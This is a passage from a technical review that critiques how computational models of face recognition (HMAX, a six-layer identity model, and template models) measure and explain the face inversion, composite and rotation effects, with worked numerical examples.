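The neurons that Taubert and colleagues recorded fired less on average to inverted faces, yet a classifier trained on their responses to inverted faces did almost as well as one trained on their responses to upright faces. Response size is therefore a poor measure of how well faces can be identified. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* nevertheless measures the inversion effect by the average activation of a network's two most face-selective channels, which could fall by half while every face remained perfectly distinguishable.

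Rescaling the distances helps less than one might expect. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* tests layers of a network for the Thatcher illusion with the index

(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

where d is the distance between a normal face and the same face with its eyes and mouth turned over. Dividing by the sum makes layers with large and small responses comparable. But it does nothing about a difference in response size between upright and inverted faces. With distances of 1.0 and 0.2, the index is 0.67 in all three rows of the table above.

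When Farzmahdi and colleagues rotated faces in steps of 5 degrees, they rescaled the distances differently, converting them to z-scores, which measure how far each value lies from the average of the set. They counted a significantly positive score as successful discrimination. But a z-score of zero only means that the distance is average, so some angles would score below zero even if people were easy to tell apart at every angle.

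Noise also distorts the distances themselves when they come from recordings. *Representational models* explains that noise always raises the expected distance, because the noise terms are squared and summed. With 100 units, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, noise adds an average of 0.5 to the squared distance between two responses. True distances of 1.0 and 0.2 will then look like about 1.22 and 0.73, which shrinks a fivefold difference to less than twofold. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that the bias differs between conditions when some are noisier than others.

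The usual remedy is cross-validation. The researcher estimates the difference between two faces twice, from independent recordings, then multiplies the two estimates number by number and adds up the products. The noise in one recording is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it cancels out on average. A model without noise doesn't need this correction, but the brain data it is compared with do.

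### Similarity matrices and VISI

A similarity matrix contains a value for every pair of images. Farzmahdi and colleagues used images of 20 people in 37 views, so their full matrix has 740 rows and 740 columns. Each entry is a Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity of two response vectors after subtracting each vector's mean. Weakening all the responses in a vector by the same factor does not change the correlation.

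They ordered the images by view and kept the 20 people in the same order within each view. If a layer responds mainly to the angle of the face, the matrix shows blocks of high correlation along its main diagonal, 20 images wide. If it responds mainly to identity, the matrix shows lines parallel to the diagonal, because the same person comes up again every 20 images. Two indices put numbers on these patterns:

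view selectivity index = mean correlation in the blocks / mean correlation elsewhere

VISI = mean correlation on the parallel lines / mean correlation elsewhere

In the formula that Farzmahdi and colleagues give for VISI, the numerator averages 36 lines of 740 entries each, and the denominator averages the other 703 lines. Both leave out the main diagonal, where each image is compared with itself. A VISI of 1 means that two views of the same person are, on average, no more similar than the other pairs, nearly all of which show two different people from different angles. If VISI drops under inversion, views of the same person have become less similar relative to those other pairs.

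Because VISI is a ratio, it can rise even when the difference between same-person pairs and other pairs shrinks. Suppose that for upright faces, same-person pairs correlate at 0.8 on average and other pairs at 0.4, so VISI is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. For inverted faces, the averages are 0.2 and 0.05, so VISI is 4. Identity selectivity has doubled by this index, but the difference between the averages has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.15. If the correlations in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.856.

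The index can also be low for a layer that identifies faces well. Many layers contain units that respond similarly to any face, which raises all the correlations. With averages of 0.95 and 0.90, VISI is only 1.06, but if the correlations vary by 0.01 within each group, the AUC is above 0.999. When the average correlation for the other pairs is close to zero, tiny changes in this denominator cause large changes in the index. If that average is negative, VISI is negative, even for a layer that identifies everyone correctly.

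Subtraction avoids the problems with zero. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* (Nili, Walther and colleagues, 2020) describes an index that subtracts the average dissimilarity between repeated measurements of the same item from the average dissimilarity between different items. When the index is computed from correlations, with views of the same person in place of repeated measurements, it equals the gap, which falls from 0.40 to 0.15 in the example. The gap must still be compared with the spread to predict errors. Nili and colleagues also warn that the index is harder to interpret because it changes when some items vary more than others.

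The size of the matrix can give a false impression of precision. The 740 images form 273,430 pairs, but each image belongs to 739 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Farzmahdi and colleagues sensibly addressed this by comparing VISI across ten independent runs of the model. However, they had used VISI on upright faces to decide which new units to keep while building the model, so a high upright VISI in the last layer is partly the result of that selection.

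Pearson correlation is a conventional choice, and other measures may suit the data better. *Measures of Neural Similarity* compares several measures on two sets of brain scans. In one set, Euclidean distance did better than Pearson correlation, while Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for noise, did worse. In the other, Mahalanobis distance did better than Pearson correlation.

### Maps in two dimensions

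Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a matrix of similarities into a map. Each image is a point, and the distances between points reflect the similarities as closely as possible. Farzmahdi and colleagues coloured the points by person. Tight clusters of one colour suggest that a layer groups different views of the same face, and looser, overlapping clusters for inverted faces suggest that it does so less well.

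Such a map illustrates separability but can't test it, because two dimensions are rarely enough. In two dimensions, at most three points can all be equally far from one another. Ten people who differ equally from one another need nine dimensions, so a two-dimensional map of them must distort some of the distances. Clusters that overlap on the map may be perfectly separate in the layer, and a classifier applied to the layer would find the boundary between them.

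The maps also depend on the researchers' choices. Farzmahdi and colleagues plotted 10 of 20 people, and a different 10 might look tidier or messier. If the program fits upright and inverted faces separately, each map has its own scale, so readers can't compare the spread of the clusters by eye. Reporting the stress, a measure of how badly the map distances fit the original ones, helps readers judge how far to trust the map. The test itself has to use the full feature vectors.

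### Separability

Separability is the distance between people relative to the spread among images of one person. For two people it is

S = ‖m₁ − m₂‖ / s

where m₁ and m₂ are their average feature vectors and s is the standard deviation of one person's images along the line that joins them. When S falls under inversion, the people have moved closer together compared with how much each of them varies. If the images scatter in a bell curve with the same spread for both people, the best accuracy in telling them apart is Φ(S/2), the formula from the distance example with image variation in place of noise.

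Even a model with no noise has this kind of spread, because photographs of a person differ in angle, light and expression. The choice of photographs therefore has a large effect on S. Photographs from a single session will give a tiny spread and inflate S, so upright and inverted scores should come from the same photographs.

If inversion weakens all responses by the same factor, the distance and the spread shrink together and S stays the same. But people presumably also have internal noise, which may not shrink. Suppose the spread of 0.25 in the distance example consisted of 0.20 from the photographs and 0.15 from fixed noise (variances add, so 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.25²). If inversion shrank the distance and the spread from the photographs to a fifth but left the noise unchanged, accuracy would fall from 97.7% to 74.0%, whereas a model without the noise would show no drop.

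Accuracy depends on the direction of the spread as well as its size. Take a layer with two units, and two people whose averages differ by one standard deviation on each, with the second person higher on both. Das and Geisler's formula for d-prime in two dimensions shows how accuracy depends on the correlation between the units' variation from image to image. If the correlation is 0.8, the best accuracy is about 70%, because the images of each person scatter mostly along the line joining the two people's averages. If the correlation is −0.8, the best accuracy is about 94%, because adding the two responses cancels most of the variation. The average spread over all directions would be the same in both cases.

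Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance in units of the spread in each direction. It requires an estimate of how every pair of units varies together, and there are seldom enough images to estimate this for large layers. C2 in the six-layer model has 1,000 units and the test set has only 740 images, so the distance can't be calculated unless the researcher simplifies the estimate. Nili and colleagues do this by "shrinkage", which pulls the estimate towards one in which the units vary independently.

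Averaging S over all pairs can also obscure changes in the pairs that cause the errors. Identification errors come mostly from people who look alike. If inversion made the layer's responses to a few lookalikes more similar and left the other pairs unchanged, the average would barely change.

In the table, "response size" is the case where inversion weakens every response by the same factor and changes nothing else. The entries assume that the test images are new photographs, not exact copies of the training images.

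| Measure | Sensitive to response size? | Needs a noise assumption to predict errors? | Directly comparable with a human score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy, same orientation in training and test | No | No | Yes, with the same task and number of choices |
| Classifier accuracy, upright training only | Usually | No | Yes, if people also learned the faces upright |
| AUC from cosine similarity | No | No | Yes, with a two-choice matching test |
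| Mean Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similarity matrix of correlations | No | Yes | Only with human similarity judgements |
| VISI and view selectivity index | No | Yes | No |
| MDS map | Depends on the distances it starts from | Yes | No |
| Separability | Only if part of the spread is fixed noise | Yes | After conversion to accuracy |

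## Layer-by-layer inversion results in a six-layer face model

In 2016, Farzmahdi and colleagues tested where the face inversion effect appears in a six-layer hierarchical model. They took the first four layers of HMAX and added a view selective layer (VSL) and an identity selective layer (ISL). They modelled the new layers on areas of the monkey brain where neurons respond to the angle of a face and, further along, to whose face it is. They then compared upright and inverted faces at two layers, C2 and the ISL. Inversion left the distance between different people's faces about the same at C2, the last of the HMAX layers, but reduced it at the ISL. They concluded that only the ISL processes faces holistically.

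### How the two added layers learn

The VSL compares C2's whole list of 1,000 numbers with lists that it stored during training. Each VSL unit holds one such list, the C2 response to a photograph of one person from one angle. Farzmahdi and colleagues give the response of unit i to the image at step t as

yᵢ(t) = (1 − α) exp(−‖X − Pᵢ‖² / 2σ) + α yᵢ(t − 1)

X is the C2 vector of the current image and Pᵢ is the unit's stored vector. The exponential is the same kind of template match as at S2, but it covers the whole vector instead of one patch. Its sharpness depends on σ, which is set to 0.5. The last term is a trace of the unit's response to the previous image, weighted by α, which is set to 0.3.

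The training set consisted of upright photographs of 50 people, each in 37 views from one profile to the other, 5 degrees apart. The program showed all the views of one person before moving on to the next. It started at a random angle and went through the other views in order, much as if the person were slowly turning their head. The VSL starts out empty, and the first photograph becomes its first unit. After that, the program stores a photograph as a new unit only if no existing unit's response to it exceeds a threshold called the vigilance parameter.

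The trace makes each unit cover a wider range of head angles. Suppose the threshold is 0.65 and a unit responded to the previous view at 0.90. The head turns a little further, and the template match drops to 0.60. On its own, this match would be too low, and the program would add a new unit. With the trace, the response is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.69, so the old unit still covers the new view. By the end of training, the VSL has about 300 units for 1,850 photographs, or about one for every six. If the units are spread evenly, each covers about 30 degrees of head turn.

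Each ISL unit has links to several VSL units and takes the largest of their responses:

zⱼ(t) = (1 − β) max yᵢ(t) + β zⱼ(t − 1)

The maximum runs over the VSL units linked to ISL unit j, and β is the weight of a second trace. During training, this trace keeps an ISL unit active while one person's head turns, so the VSL units for that person's different views all link to the same ISL unit. A blank grey image after the last view clears all activity, and the next person's views link to a different ISL unit. The finished layer has fewer than 50 units.

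Training depends on knowing which images show the same person, although the model never receives names. The blank image marks where one person's images end and the next person's begin. Farzmahdi and colleagues kept a new ISL unit only if it helped distinguish between the upright faces of 20 other people.

Each ISL unit responds to a new face according to how closely it resembles the stored views linked to that unit, so the feature vector is a list of resemblances. A stranger might score 0.7 on one training person's unit, 0.2 on another's and 0.5 on a third's. The same stranger in profile should produce a similar list, because the maximum can come from the stored profiles instead of the stored front views. A layer trained on 50 people can therefore be used to tell other people apart.

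### Upright and inverted faces at C2 and the ISL

With upright photographs of 20 new people, the three highest layers behaved as Farzmahdi and colleagues intended. The VSL grouped the images mainly by angle, and the ISL grouped them mainly by person. C2 grouped them somewhat by angle and hardly at all by person. The table gives the results of the inversion tests and two related tests.

| Test | C2 | ISL |
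|---|---|---|
| Distance between people seen from the same angle | No significant drop with inversion, or a very weak one at a few angles | Smaller for inverted faces at every angle |
| VISI | Low even for upright faces | Lower for inverted faces than for upright ones |
| Faces rotated from 0 to 180 degrees in the picture plane | Distances above average at small and very large rotations | Distances above average only up to about 25 degrees |
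| Composite faces | No clear difference between aligned and misaligned pairs | Misaligned pairs count as the same more often |

The similarity matrices and two-dimensional maps of the ISL showed the same difference. Inverted faces had fainter identity lines in the matrices and looser clusters in the maps than upright faces did, though both cover only eight of the 37 views.

Farzmahdi and colleagues suggested that the model processes all views holistically, as people seem to, because the ISL distances fell at every angle from front view to profile. They cite *The Face Inversion Effect Following Pitch and Yaw Rotations*, in which Favelle and Palmisano (2012) expected people to show inversion effects for heads turned to the side by any amount, partly because McKone had found signs of holistic processing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. But the model was trained equally often on each of the 37 angles,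 which is enough to explain an equal advantage for upright faces at every angle. Heads tilted up or down would be a better test. Favelle and Palmisano suspected that people might show little inversion effect for faces tilted by 75 degrees, which are hard to recognise even upright. The model was not trained on tilted faces, so its responses to them should be weak even when the faces are upright, and inversion should reduce those responses less.

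### Why inverted faces move closer together

The model's equations suggest how the ISL distances can shrink while the C2 distances stay the same. The explanation below is an inference, because Farzmahdi and colleagues did not report the two layers' average responses.

Suppose that turning a face upside down changes everyone's C2 vector in the same way, with each of the 1,000 numbers going up or down by 0.05. The distance between any two people at C2 then stays the same, but the vectors stored in the VSL remain among the upright faces. If the shift is at right angles to the differences between upright faces, it adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the squared distance between a face and every stored vector. With σ at 0.5, this multiplies every template match by e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. The ISL takes the largest of these matches, so its responses and the distances between people at the ISL both shrink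 to about 8% of their upright values.

A change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small and would be barely noticeable in any single C2 unit. The VSL's response changes so much because the layer adds up a thousand small mismatches before applying the exponential. Its units are narrowly tuned to whole upright faces, so almost anything else will produce a weak response.

This example reproduces the distance results at both layers, yet the inverted faces in it are as distinct as the upright ones, because every ISL response has shrunk by the same factor. The distance result alone therefore can't establish that the ISL loses information about identity. (The distances in the published graphs are normalised, but without a formula, so it is unclear whether the normalisation removes differences in response size.)

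The drop in VISI is better evidence. Uniform shrinking of the responses would have left VISI unchanged, so inversion must also alter the *pattern* of responses across the ISL. This could happen if some stored faces fit upside-down faces less badly than others do. A difference of 1 in squared distance makes one template match 2.7 times as strong as another, so a few ISL units would dominate the response to every inverted face. Different people would produce similar patterns, the correlations between them would rise, and VISI would fall towards 1. VISI has the weaknesses of any ratio, but the fading lines in the similarity matrix support the same conclusion.

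### Where the effect begins

Farzmahdi and colleagues did not test the VSL with inverted faces, so their results show only that the drop starts after C2, at the VSL, the ISL, or both. The maximum operation suggests the VSL is involved. An ISL unit can respond weakly only if every VSL unit linked to it responds weakly, so if inversion weakens the ISL, it must already have weakened the VSL.

A better way to check this would be to measure how well the VSL separates different people seen from the same angle. VISI would be the wrong index because the VSL groups faces by angle and has little identity selectivity to lose. If the VSL already showed the full drop, the narrow tuning to whole stored faces would explain the inversion effect, and the maximum over views would contribute little.

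Inversion must also change the C2 vectors, even though it leaves the average distance between different people's vectors much the same. The ISL receives information about the photograph only through C2, so if a face produced the same C2 vector upright and inverted, it would produce the same ISL response too. For the same reason, the ISL can't contain any information about who is in a photograph that C2 lacks. Farzmahdi and colleagues write that C2 is not informative enough about identity, but they measured how prominent identity is at C2 compared with other differences, such as the angle of the head. The later layers make the identity information easier to read out.

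Another problem is that C2's VISI for upright faces is already close to the value for a layer that is not selective for identity, which is about 1. Inversion can therefore lower the index only slightly, even if it makes individual people much harder to tell apart. A classifier trained on C2 would show whether the layer carries identity information that inversion could reduce. The distance measure does not have this floor, so its result at C2 is better evidence that inversion has little effect there.

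Even that result does not hold for C2 in general. *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* (Tan and Poggio, 2016) reports an inversion effect at C2 that grew when the templates were widened. The model has no layers after C2, so the effect must come from the templates at S2. Inversion also lowered the average response of the C2 units.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Tan and Poggio used one template size in each simulation, while Farzmahdi and colleagues mixed four sizes, from 4 by 4 up to 16 by 16 units, so the small templates may have diluted the effect of the large ones. Tan and Poggio also took all their templates at one coarse scale, where a 12 by 12 template covers 39% of the face. At a finer scale, a template with the same number of units would cover much less of the face and could miss the arrangement of the features. Finally,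 Tan and Poggio cropped the faces in their photographs to an oval without hair or outline, which removes features that might distinguish people equally well in either orientation.

Anyone with the six-layer model could calculate the C2 distances separately for each template size, which would settle much of this. If the largest templates showed an inversion effect on their own, the claim that the effect first appears after C2 would be wrong for this model as well.

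### Turning a face step by step

For the rotation test, Farzmahdi and colleagues used front views of 20 people, each face framed by a circular aperture. They rotated the faces from 0 to 180 degrees and calculated z-scores of the distances between people at each step. At the ISL, the scores were significantly positive only up to about 25 degrees.

Because z-scores are relative to the average over all the angles, 25 degrees reflects the shape of the curve, not the point at which discrimination fails. If the distance fell linearly from 0 to 180 degrees, it would stay above average until 90 degrees. The distance must fall steeply at first and change much less afterwards to drop below average at around 30 degrees. For instance, a curve that fell linearly to its lowest value at 30 degrees and then stayed flat would be above average up to 25 degrees and below average from 30 degrees on.

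People's accuracy at recognizing rotated faces declines fairly steadily over the whole range, unlike the model's curve, and in search tasks their reaction times change most at around 90 degrees. Farzmahdi and colleagues considered their result consistent with an experiment by Valentine and Bruce (1988) in which reaction times rose as faces turned from 0 to 180 degrees. Both results get worse with rotation, but they match poorly because the reaction times keep rising up to 180 degrees, while the model's drop is mostly over by 30 degrees.

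The choice of linking rule, the assumption that converts distances into predicted human answers, could remove part of this mismatch. If two upright faces were eight times as far apart as the standard deviation of an observer's noise, halving the distance would lower accuracy only from about 99.997% to 97.7%. Distance could therefore fall steeply at small rotations while accuracy fell only slightly. But no rule of this kind can make accuracy keep falling between 90 and 180 degrees if the distances hardly change there. The published z-scores don't show whether the linking rule explains part of the mismatch, because z-scoring removes the size of the original distances.

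The ISL curve looks more like one of the human curves for holistic processing. In *Holistic face representation is highly orientation-specific*, the composite effect dropped sharply between 0 and 30 degrees but was still detectable at 120 degrees. The steady decline up to sideways faces in *The Effect of Face Orientation on Holistic Processing* fits the model less well. If the ISL represents only holistic processing, people must also use something else to recognise faces at larger angles, and the model would need a second route from an earlier layer to the answer.

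Distances in C2 followed a quite different pattern, above average at small rotations, below average in the middle of the range, and above average again when the faces were nearly upside down. Farzmahdi and colleagues took this as a sign that C2 processes faces part by part.

The filters at the bottom of the model plausibly explain this. Eyebrows, eyelids and lips are mostly horizontal, and a quarter turn makes them vertical, so templates full of horizontal edges no longer match well. Another quarter turn makes the edges horizontal again. Because the two sides of a face are nearly mirror images, a half turn is also much like flipping the face from top to bottom, so a template of the left corner of a mouth can match a mouth corner of the inverted face fairly well. Comparing only upright and fully inverted faces could therefore make C2 seem insensitive to orientation when it is sensitive to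 most other rotations.

Farzmahdi and colleagues note that people's naming times for rotated objects show a pattern like C2's, citing Jolicoeur (1985). This fits the idea that people recognise objects by their parts. But the C2 curve comes from pictures of faces, so it shows how a part-based layer handles faces. To compare C2 with people's naming of objects, the model would need to be tested on the same objects.

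### Composite faces

Farzmahdi and colleagues found further evidence of holistic processing in the ISL by testing the model with composite faces. They combined the top halves of 10 people's faces with five different bottom halves each. In one version the halves lined up, and in the other they were shifted sideways.

To turn the model's responses into answers, they took two composites with the same top half, measured the distance d between their feature vectors, and calculated a similarity of e^(−d). If the similarity was above a threshold, the pair counted as "same", the correct answer. They repeated this for thresholds from 0 to 1. As with people, the ISL gave more correct answers for misaligned pairs than for aligned ones at every threshold above 0.25, which corresponds to distance cutoffs below about 1.39. At C2 there was no clear difference between aligned and misaligned pairs.

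They explain the contrast by noting that C2 units match separate pieces of the image, whereas the later units receive input from all the pieces at once. They also cite Robinson and Rolls (2015), who found that HMAX units responded to both scrambled and intact faces, while units in another model, VisNet, responded only to intact ones.

A simpler explanation would also cover the inversion result. A misaligned face is unlike any face in the training set, so it should fit the stored vectors badly and produce weak responses in the VSL and ISL, and weak responses lie close together. Two misaligned composites would then count as the same whether or not their top halves matched, and the model would get more answers right without being any better at isolating the top half.

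Pairs with different top halves would distinguish between these explanations, but the test included none. If the ISL also classified more of these pairs as the same when they were misaligned, its apparent composite effect would be a general loss of discrimination. If it still distinguished them, the case for holistic processing would be much stronger. Human experiments that score only the pairs with identical top halves have a similar weakness, because they can't separate a change in what people see from a greater tendency to answer "same".

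The composite effect does not require a layer above C2 either, since Tan and Poggio produced it there with large templates. Even single C2 units with large templates showed the effect, though each template covered less than half of the face. Tan and Poggio too scored only pairs with identical top halves, so their result is open to the same objection. But it conflicts with the conclusion of Farzmahdi and colleagues that HMAX alone cannot produce a composite effect.

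### Accuracy, training and objects

Farzmahdi and colleagues describe their inversion test as a face identification task, but they report no identification accuracy for inverted faces, even in the supplement to the 2015 version of their paper. For upright faces, they measured accuracy by training a classifier on one view of each person and testing it on the others. Accuracy fell as the test view moved away from the training view, and views between the front and the profile gave the best results overall. Running the same classifier on inverted faces would have produced a percentage to compare with human scores. Training it separately on upright and inverted images would also have shown whether identity information was missing from the ISL or had only changed its form.

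Their test of the other-race effect, people's greater difficulty with faces of races other than their own, was more thorough. They trained the model on Asian faces and tested it on Asian and white faces, measuring distance and classifier accuracy. The model did better with Asian faces by both measures. When they trained it on white faces instead, the advantage switched to white faces.

No such reversal test exists for inversion in this model. If the stored-template explanation is right, training the model on upside-down faces should produce an advantage for upside-down faces, as it has in deep networks. A similar result here would mean that the inversion effect and the other-race effect both arise because the ISL best separates the kinds of face it has stored. The inversion effect would still be a real property of the model, but it would provide little evidence about whether upright faces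 receive a special kind of processing.

The study did not test inverted objects, but its supplement gives some idea of what would happen. Farzmahdi and colleagues showed the VSL 16 images from each of eight categories, including human faces, animal bodies, fruit, gadgets and plants, and it responded strongly to faces and face-like images. If the later layers respond weakly to upright houses, they would barely tell them apart, and inversion could not reduce that ability much further. Subtracting the small drop for houses from the large drop for faces would give a strict inversion effect. Yet people in Yin's experiment recognised 81% of the upright houses, so a model that can't tell upright houses apart would not match them.

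A fairer test would give the model a way to recognise objects. Farzmahdi and colleagues suggest that C2 is rich enough for this, which implies a model that recognises objects from C2 and faces from the ISL. Since their C2 distances hardly changed when faces were inverted, such a model might recognise inverted objects almost as well as upright ones but inverted faces much worse, as people do. The objects would have to resemble one another about as closely as faces do. In *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998), rotating pictures of familiar objects made them harder for people to recognise, especially when the alternatives looked similar.

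## Template models fitted to human face discrimination

Farzmahdi and colleagues added two face-specific layers to HMAX. Other researchers have argued that ordinary template matching produces the inversion effect without face-specific mechanisms, provided the templates are sharply tuned enough or large enough. Jiang, Riesenhuber and colleagues argued for sharp tuning in 2006, using a model they fitted to human data. Tan and Poggio based their argument for large templates on simulations that grew out of Tan's doctoral thesis.

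### Sharply tuned face units

Jiang and colleagues tried to explain the 2004 experiment by Riesenhuber and colleagues, in which inversion impaired people's judgements of features and of spacing by similar amounts. Their model starts with the four layers of HMAX. Tan (2012) reports in *Towards a unified account of face (and maybe object) processing* that the S2 templates cover only 2 by 2 C1 units and that there are 256 C2 units. The original HMAX used all 256 ways of placing one of four orientations at each of four neighbouring positions (4⁴), so these features are no more specific to faces than to cars.

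Only the top units are specific to faces. Each one stores the C2 vector of an upright example face, and its response falls along a bell curve as a new face's C2 vector gets further from the stored one. (The VSL in the six-layer model works similarly, but adds a trace of the previous image.) Two faces count as different if their response patterns across these units differ enough.

Jiang and colleagues traced the inversion effect to the width of the bell curve. A unit's response is exp(−d²/w), where d² is the squared distance between its stored vector and the face, and w sets the width. An invented example shows why the width matters. Suppose that d² is 0.2 for face A and 0.6 for face B, and that inverting the faces adds 1.0 to both.

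| Tuning | Upright A and B | Difference | Inverted A and B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (w = 0.5) | 0.67 and 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.09 and 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Broad (w = 5) | 0.96 and 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.79 and 0.73 | 0.06 |

The sharp unit separates the upright faces five times as well as the broad one, but inversion reduces the difference between its responses by 86%, compared with 18% for the broad unit. In this example, sharper tuning improves performance on upright faces and leaves performance on inverted faces about the same. People's face recognition develops in a similar way as they grow up.

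This also offers an explanation of the inversion effect in the strict sense. Jiang and colleagues proposed that people have sharply tuned units for faces, because they are expert at telling faces apart, and more broadly tuned units for cars and other objects. Inversion should then impair discrimination more for faces. Tan reviewed the existing models in 2012 and found that only this one explained the extra loss for faces by a definite mechanism. However, the researchers inferred the difference in tuning width from people's expertise. The idea predicts that experts in another class of object should show a large inversion effect for that class, as the dog judges and budgerigar experts did.

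Tan points out a drawback of sharp tuning. A unit that responds only to faces very similar to its stored example is little use for detecting whether a picture contains a face, and broadening its tuning removes the inversion effect. The brain would therefore need other, more broadly tuned units to detect faces, which people do easily even when the faces are inverted.

### What the researchers fitted and what they predicted

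Jiang and colleagues adjusted the model until it reproduced the 2004 results. They fitted at least two parameters this way, including the tuning width and the number of active face units that count towards a comparison. The results consist of only four averages, for feature and spacing changes in each orientation, so matching them is not a severe test. Tan also notes that recordings from neurons leave many of HMAX's own parameters undetermined, which gives modellers even more freedom.

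The fit settles one disputed point by showing that a model can match how well people discriminate faces by spacing and by features, both upright and inverted, without measuring the distance between the eyes.

The settings that fitted the data also implied that people tell faces apart using a "sparse population code of sharply tuned face neurons". In such a code, each face activates only a few neurons, and a somewhat different face activates different ones. Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction in the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that is especially active when people look at faces.

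Brain scans can't show the tuning of single neurons, so the test relied on adaptation, the drop in a region's response to a second picture when it activates the same neurons as the first. The researchers morphed faces into one another in small steps to make pairs that differed by known amounts. If the neurons are sharply tuned, the response to the second face should rise as the pair becomes less alike, then level off once the two faces activate separate groups of neurons, since making the faces more different can't separate the groups any further. People's ability to tell the faces apart should level off too.

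The scans matched the model's prediction, according to *Explaining how the brain recognizes faces* (2006), a press release from the journal's publisher, Cell Press. This is better evidence than the behavioural fit, because the researchers derived the prediction from settings they had chosen to match a different experiment.

But other kinds of tuning remain possible. *Perceptual shape sensitivity to upright and inverted faces* (2010), which also used morphed faces and adaptation, describes a rival account in which single neurons are broadly tuned and fine discrimination comes from the relationship between many of them. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* (Carlin and Kriegeskorte, 2017) compared several models with people's brain responses to 24 faces. In the fusiform face area, units tuned to example faces did worse than units with "ramp" tuning. A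 ramp unit's response keeps rising as a face becomes more extreme in some direction, instead of peaking at a stored face. But a model made of weighted edge filters, much like those in S1, did about as well as the ramps. These data are therefore evidence against tuning to stored examples, but they don't clearly show which model should replace it.

Jiang and colleagues also ran their model on cars, and it showed the same recognition characteristics as with faces, which supports their claim that the mechanism is general. But a model with units tuned as sharply to cars as to faces represents someone with unusual expertise in cars. For everyone else, the strict inversion effect still depends on the assumption that car units are more broadly tuned.

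### Templates that cover more of the face

Tan left out the face units and changed the S2 templates instead. His thesis compares two kinds of template, both measuring 12 by 12 C1 units and taken from photographs of faces. HMAX processes every photograph at several resolutions, and Tan took one kind of template at a coarse scale and the other at a fine scale. A coarse template covers 39% of the face, while a fine one covers only 14%, because the face spans about 36 by 28 units at the fine scale.

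The coarse templates reproduced the composite effect and the fine ones did not. Both kinds compare 576 numbers (12 × 12 × 4 orientations), so the number of inputs can't explain the difference. But the coarse templates contain less fine detail, which might explain it.

The later simulations, starting with *Faces as a "Model Category" for Visual Object Recognition* (Tan and Poggio, 2013), removed this second possibility by taking all the templates from the coarse scale and varying only their size. The templates were 12 by 12, 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 units, covering 39%, 17% or 4% of the face. However, the number of inputs now changed with template size, from 576 to 256 to 64. The two comparisons therefore have different flaws, but the share of the face that a template covers varied in both, so it is the most likely cause of the composite effect in this model.

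Tan and Poggio used front-view photographs of 100 men. They cut 20 templates at random from each of 50 faces and kept the other 50 faces for testing. In the 2016 version, the medium and small templates were the central portions of the large ones, so all three sets covered the same places on the same faces.

The inversion effect was measured as the average distance between the C2 vectors of upright test faces minus the average for inverted ones, calculated over all 1,225 possible pairs. This difference was larger with large templates than with medium ones (p = 0.023) and larger with medium templates than with small ones (p = 0.012).

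A thousand large templates cover the face far more times than a thousand small ones, which could inflate their distances. Tan and Poggio therefore used only 100 large or 150 medium templates at a time, against all 1,000 small ones. This put the large templates at a considerable disadvantage, because Euclidean distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of units. Cutting 1,000 units to 100 shrinks every distance, and every drop in distance, to about a third. The large templates still showed the biggest drop.

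For the composite effect, they combined the top and bottom halves of 20 faces and dimmed the bottom halves to a tenth of their brightness, to imitate a person concentrating on the top. A pair of composites counted as "same" if the distance between them fell below a threshold, set so that the model got about 75% of the aligned pairs right. The model did better on misaligned pairs than on aligned ones with large templates (p = 0.001), but not with small ones (p = 0.85).

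In their 2014 memo, Tan and Poggio repeated the composite test with inverted faces, and the effect disappeared for large templates as well. Many experimenters find the same with people. But misaligned faces may still count as the same only because they fit the templates badly. An inverted face already fits the templates badly, so misaligning it may weaken the responses little further.

The third test was the part-whole effect. The model compared a study face with either two whole faces that differed only around the eyes or the two pairs of eyes shown alone. It picked whichever was closer at C2, and was correct more often with whole faces. This advantage was larger with large templates (p = 0.001), but small templates also produced it.

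Small templates abolished the composite effect but only reduced the inversion and part-whole effects. Tan and Poggio describe the remaining inversion effect as "minimal", and they take these results as a sign that holistic processing comes in degrees. They also consider the word "holistic" somewhat misleading, since a template that covers less than half the face is enough.

Tan and Poggio measured the inversion effect as a drop in the distance between C2 responses to different faces, but this distance can shrink just because the responses are weaker. Inversion did lower the C2 units' average response, most of all with large templates. They checked that this was not due to a different starting level by comparing only units whose average response to upright faces lay between 0.75 and 0.80, but the check does not show that the units lost information about identity. The composite and part-whole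 tests produce right and wrong answers, so their results are easier to compare with people's. The bootstrap p-values in the 2016 paper come from resampling the model's C2 units, so they suggest that another draw of templates would give the same result but are little evidence that another set of faces would.

The simulations used only faces, so they yield a strict inversion effect only if we assume that the brain uses large templates for faces and small ones for everything else. Tan and Poggio suggested in 2013 that babies might acquire large face templates by often seeing faces close up. As support, they cited a study in which people deprived of sight in early infancy showed no composite effect. By 2016 they took no position on how large templates arise, or on whether experts could acquire them for other things.

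### Template size or position in the hierarchy

If large templates produce an inversion effect at C2, the layer's place in the hierarchy does not explain why the six-layer model shows almost no effect there. The obvious alternative explanation is that the model's templates, which ranged from 4 to 16 units across, may have included too few large ones. The share of a face that a template covers also depends on the scale. A template 16 units across would cover 68% of a face at Tan's coarse scale but only 25% at his fine scale.

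Template size can't be the whole story, however. The S2 templates of Jiang and colleagues are smaller than any of these, and their model still shows an inversion effect, because of the sharply tuned units above C2. Putting the results together gives three of the four possible combinations:

| Where the effect is measured | Small S2 templates | Large S2 templates |
|---|---|---|
| At C2 | Small effect (Tan and Poggio) | Large effect (Tan and Poggio) |
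| At whole-face units above C2 | Clear effect (Jiang and colleagues) | Open |

The entries come from different models, photographs and measures, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that neither template size nor layer alone determines the effect. In every case with a sizeable effect, a single unit has to match a large part of an upright face closely. A large S2 template does this directly, while a face unit above C2 does it indirectly, by comparing the whole list of C2 responses with a stored list. On this reading, the effect appeared late in the six-layer model because its designers put the units that compare whole faces there.

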